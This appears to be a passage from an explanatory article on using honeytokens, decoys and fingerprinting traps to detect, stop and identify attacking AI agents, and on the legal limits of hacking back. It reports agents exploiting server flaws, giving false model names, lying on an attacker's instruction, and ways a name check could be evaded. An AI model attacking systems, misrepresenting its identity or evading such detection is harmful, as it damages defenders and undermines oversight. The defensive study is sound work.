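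The run shows why agents might skip decoys, since an agent that already has a working key has no reason to explore. Ghifiardi therefore concluded that traps have to be placed where the agent must go. A single run can't show how often agents skip decoys.

### Hardening with and without a trap

He then put the trap where the leak had been and ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions. The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with eight requests per session. Its prompt gave the addresses of the debug page and the export function, so the test measured only whether it could exploit a known flaw.

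| Condition | Debug page | Records exported | Agent lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Returns an error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with a trap | Shows a honeytoken key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The sessions were matched, so each baseline session had a counterpart in the other conditions with the same seed. If the defence had no effect, a pair with different outcomes would be equally likely to differ in either direction. The probability that all 20 pairs would favour the same side is

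2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000002

The defence worked, but the trap prevented nothing that a plain error page didn't also prevent. In the trapped condition, any agent that used the honeytoken lost access for 15 minutes. The one agent that kept its access had read the bait but sent a different key, which the service rejected.

The comparison couldn't have favoured the trap on prevention. The server had one flaw and hardening removed it, which left nothing for the trap to prevent. Real servers also have flaws that their owners don't know about, which is the situation Mantis was designed for. Let u be the probability that such a flaw remains, h the probability that the agent exploits it if nothing interferes, and b the probability that the agent first takes the bait and loses access. The probability of a break-in is then

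- u × h with hardening alone
- u × h × (1 − b) with hardening and a trap

On Ghifiardi's server u was zero, so b made no difference. With invented values of 30 percent for u, 50 percent for h and 80 percent for b, the trap would cut the risk from 15 to 3 percent. The formula assumes that an agent that loses access can't return from another address. An experiment could estimate b by replacing one flaw with bait and leaving a second one open. AgentSnare reports that agents failed to exploit flaws that stayed open, which suggests that deception can help when a real flaw remains.

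### Why detection needs less from a trap

A trap can prevent a break-in only if it keeps the agent away from the real target for the whole attack, but it can detect one from a single contact. That contact sets off the alarm, even if the agent recognises the trap a moment later and goes back to the real flaw.

Traps that fail to stop an attack may therefore still help detect it. Five of the 13 static traps in the AgentSnare comparison drew one or two actions before the agent moved on, which could be enough to trigger an alarm. An agent may trigger the alarm even if it suspects a trap, since the models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* attacked most of the traps they recognised.

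Hardening alone gives a weaker signal than deception. A server can log every request for a missing debug page, but ordinary scanners request such pages constantly. The use of a key planted only as bait is much better evidence, because a visitor can use it only after reading the bait.

An alarm alone doesn't stop an attack, however. In Tracebit's October study, agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs in an account protected only by ordinary canaries. A trap can prevent serious damage only if the agent touches it early enough and the alarm triggers a response.

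### From alert to revocation

Ghifiardi tested an automatic response on Google Cloud. He used the open-source honeypot OpenCanary and a gateway that checked every request to the records service. He gave the attacker a valid key, so that only the alert could stop it.

The attacker, a scripted client in this test, logged in to the honeypot. The gateway revoked its access 13 milliseconds after OpenCanary recorded the login. The attacker's next export request failed within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though it used a valid key. A legitimate client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded.

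An earlier version of the gateway took up to 266 milliseconds. Both figures are single measurements from a small test system, but even a response a hundred times slower would take only about half a minute. Tracebit's ordinary canaries gave a median warning of eight minutes, which is ample time for a program to respond, though short for a person.

Automatic revocation also lets an attacker who can forge alerts make the defender lock out its own customers. Ghifiardi's gateway therefore accepted only alerts with a valid cryptographic signature and rejected any that were more than 30 seconds old or that it had already processed. It refused the forged and replayed alerts he sent.

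Revoking one client doesn't necessarily stop a team. In a run with five attacking agents, three used the honeytoken and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server showed it to them. Their 58 later requests failed, but the other two agents kept their access. None of the five exported any records, but this can't be credited to the defence, because all 90 of their export requests went to an address that didn't exist. If the agents share notes, those that still have access could also learn which key to avoid.

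### When legitimate agents and staff take the bait

A honeytoken's alarm is convincing because legitimate users have no reason to touch the token. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, however, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its prompt opened the debug page, chose the "leaked" key instead and lost access.

That agent ran on the 4-billion-parameter model. In the run with five attackers, a legitimate agent on the larger model saw the bait and left it alone. Two runs can't establish how common the mistake is, but even a low rate matters if legitimate sessions far outnumber attacks.

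Suppose a service handles 1,000 legitimate agent sessions and one attack a day, and the attacker takes the bait 95 percent of the time. If one in 100 legitimate sessions also takes it, there are about 10 false alarms a day, and the probability that an alarm is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%

If only one in 10,000 takes it, the probability rises to about 90 percent. A company could estimate its own rate by testing its agents on the decoys before deploying either.

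Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding in ways that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as his 15-minute revocations. The response also depends on identifying the right client, because a gateway that tells clients apart by network address can cut off everyone who shares that address.

False statements carry a different risk because people and authorised tools may believe them. A fake flaw might waste an hour of an administrator's time. A false notice that a server is fully updated could be worse, because the administrator might leave a real flaw unfixed. Tracebit's fake report, which labelled real targets as canaries, could lead an authorised tester to skip them. A defender can give staff and authorised tools a list of everything planted, but an intruder who finds the list can avoid every trap. Honeytokens are less likely to mislead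 staff and authorised tools because they contain no claims about whether a system is secure.

### Identifying the model and harness

A trap can also help identify the software behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues designed traps that require an agent to leave identifying evidence to get what it wants. The title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of a word revealed where they came from.

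One trap is a server that offers keys and passwords for electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools, and requires agents to name their model before they connect. Once connected, an agent must write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change, before it receives the keys.

Agents often give false model names. Across three traps, 32 percent of runs included at least one, often the name of a retired model. One agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 69 different strings as its model name and gave the true one only once. Pasquini and colleagues keep a list of common false names and accept the first valid name that isn't on it. This rule identified the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for accepting the first name given.

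If the agent gives no valid name, the software compares its writing with samples from known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the less common ones and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. Each known model m has a similar list, Tₘ, based on its earlier attacks. The software chooses the model that maximises

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

where μ is the average over the known samples, and the cosine measures how similar the two lists are after subtracting that average. Adding a new model requires only a few recorded attacks, with no retraining.

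With 15 candidate models, writing style alone identified the right one 36 to 54 percent of the time, depending on the trap and the test, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. On the same two traps, the names agents gave were enough to identify the model in 88 to 90 percent of runs, and combining names with style raised this to 90 to 92 percent. Most of the accuracy therefore came from agents that gave their real names. The combined results held up when the attacker used a harness or pursued a task that was missing from the samples.

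A different trap identifies the harness by leaking three credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent shortens certain credentials before the model sees them. OpenClaw masks passwords that appear in web addresses, while OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened credential, the defender can tell which harness shortened it. The trap also delays one reply by 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether the harness runs several commands at once. It identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the behavior used to identify it may come from the model.

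An informed attacker can tell the agent to lie. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a particular false name, the models did so in 92 percent of runs. Accuracy based on names fell from 95 to 8 percent, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81 to 77 percent.

The suggested check, believing a name only if the defender has writing samples for that model, raised the combined accuracy from 8 to 79 percent. But the false names in the test all belonged to models without samples. An attacker could get past this check by claiming to be a model that the defender has samples for. Requiring the name and the writing style to agree would be safer.

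### Using the identification to choose a defence

Knowing which model an agent runs on could help a defender, because many payloads work on some models and fail on others. Guardrail triggers need different text for Chinese and Western models, and payloads that use rare tokens depend on the model's vocabulary. A defender who recognised GPT-6 Astra could leave out Tracebit's fake report, which stopped four other models but not Astra. The harness matters too, since AgentTrap captured keys from only two of eight harnesses.

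Nobody has tested choosing a payload this way during an attack. Pasquini and colleagues identified the software afterwards, from recordings. There may be enough time to do it live, since an agent using Kimi K3 took about a minute in one recorded run to write the required documents and receive its first set of keys. The defender would still misidentify the model about one time in 10, or more often if the attacker lied, so a payload that helps some models would remain risky.

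Identifying attacking agents can already help defenders decide which agents to test their defences against. In a small deployment outside the laboratory, the traps recorded a real attack attempt by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests had included neither that model nor that harness.

### Upkeep

Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because each use makes a technique more widely known. They therefore have AI agents design and revise the traps. Claude Opus 5 writes a trap, and agents running on five models attack it. Another agent checks whether the attackers can be told apart using the recordings. The attackers are then asked whether they noticed the trap and why they acted as they did, and the design agents use the answers in the next version.

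This saves human work but requires repeated test attacks. Traps also add software that can have flaws. Ghifiardi found two in the program he used to monitor his experiments, one of which could have let a visitor reach other internal machines. Replacing the leaking debug page with an error page would have needed almost no upkeep, which is a good reason to fix known flaws before adding bait to them.

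### Legal limits on striking back

Some traps reach beyond the defender's network. Mantis can open a reverse shell on the attacker's computer, and NebuSec's decoys ran code in ARTEX's container. In the United States, the main legal obstacle to such traps is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*18 U.S.C. § 1030*). The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to knowingly transmit code that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. It also covers foreign computers whose use affects US commerce. It exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for a victim who retaliates.

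Planting a command that opens a reverse shell seems hard to defend on the grounds that the attacker's own agent chose to run it. The defender planted the command to get access, and the operator never agreed to give it.

A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Title 6 § 1503*, lets a private organisation run defensive measures on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent. The definition of a defensive measure in *Title 6 § 650* (2024) excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner hasn't consented.

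Honeytokens and false files on the defender's own servers fit this definition, but a reverse shell doesn't. A tarpit that only wastes the agent's time probably fits too, although the definition doesn't say what counts as substantial harm. The permission comes from a 2015 act that Congress has extended only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and a longer extension is pending.

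AgentTrap's key capture is less clear-cut. The agent sends the key to the defender's server, so the defender doesn't enter the attacker's machine. Using the key would be harder to justify, because the defender would be logging in to an AI company's service with someone else's credentials. The defender could avoid that problem by reporting the key to the company, which could disable it.

### Who owns the attacking machine

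The main ethical objection is that a counterattack may hit the wrong person, because attackers often work through computers they have rented or broken into. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026), by a former US Army lawyer, reports that Microsoft drew criticism in 2013 for harming innocent third parties when it took down Citadel, a network of hijacked computers.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a more recent example of the danger. If the company's decoys had automatically counterattacked, they could have compromised systems at OpenAI, which had not intended an attack.

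In the Mantis paper, Pasquini and colleagues reply that their system sends its payload only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, so it is reasonable to assume malicious intent. Control of the attacking machine could then help the defender learn who is responsible and disrupt the rest of the campaign. But the exploit doesn't show who owns the computer that the hostile software runs on. The researchers acknowledge the legal and ethical problems, and they confined their tests to controlled environments. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Ateniese and their co-authors write that such techniques aren't generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

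*Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the defender hides tracking material in files that an attacker may steal. It presents this as a way to gather intelligence without breaking into the attacker's systems, and warns that active counterattacks risk violating national and international law. A stolen honeytoken can raise an alarm on the defender's own server when someone tries to use it, but a stolen file that runs code on the thief's computer raises the same objections as a reverse shell.

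Companies may soon have a legal way to strike back under government control. In August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered a programme in which vetted companies can spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups. The order doesn't change US anti-hacking laws, according to KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). Companies need a federal contract and written approval for each operation, and must stop if they find they have mistakenly hit a computer in the United States. The programme also excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, so it might not cover a state-sponsored attacker such as GTG-1002. A decoy that opens a reverse shell on any machine that triggers it wouldn't qualify, because officials must approve the target beforehand.
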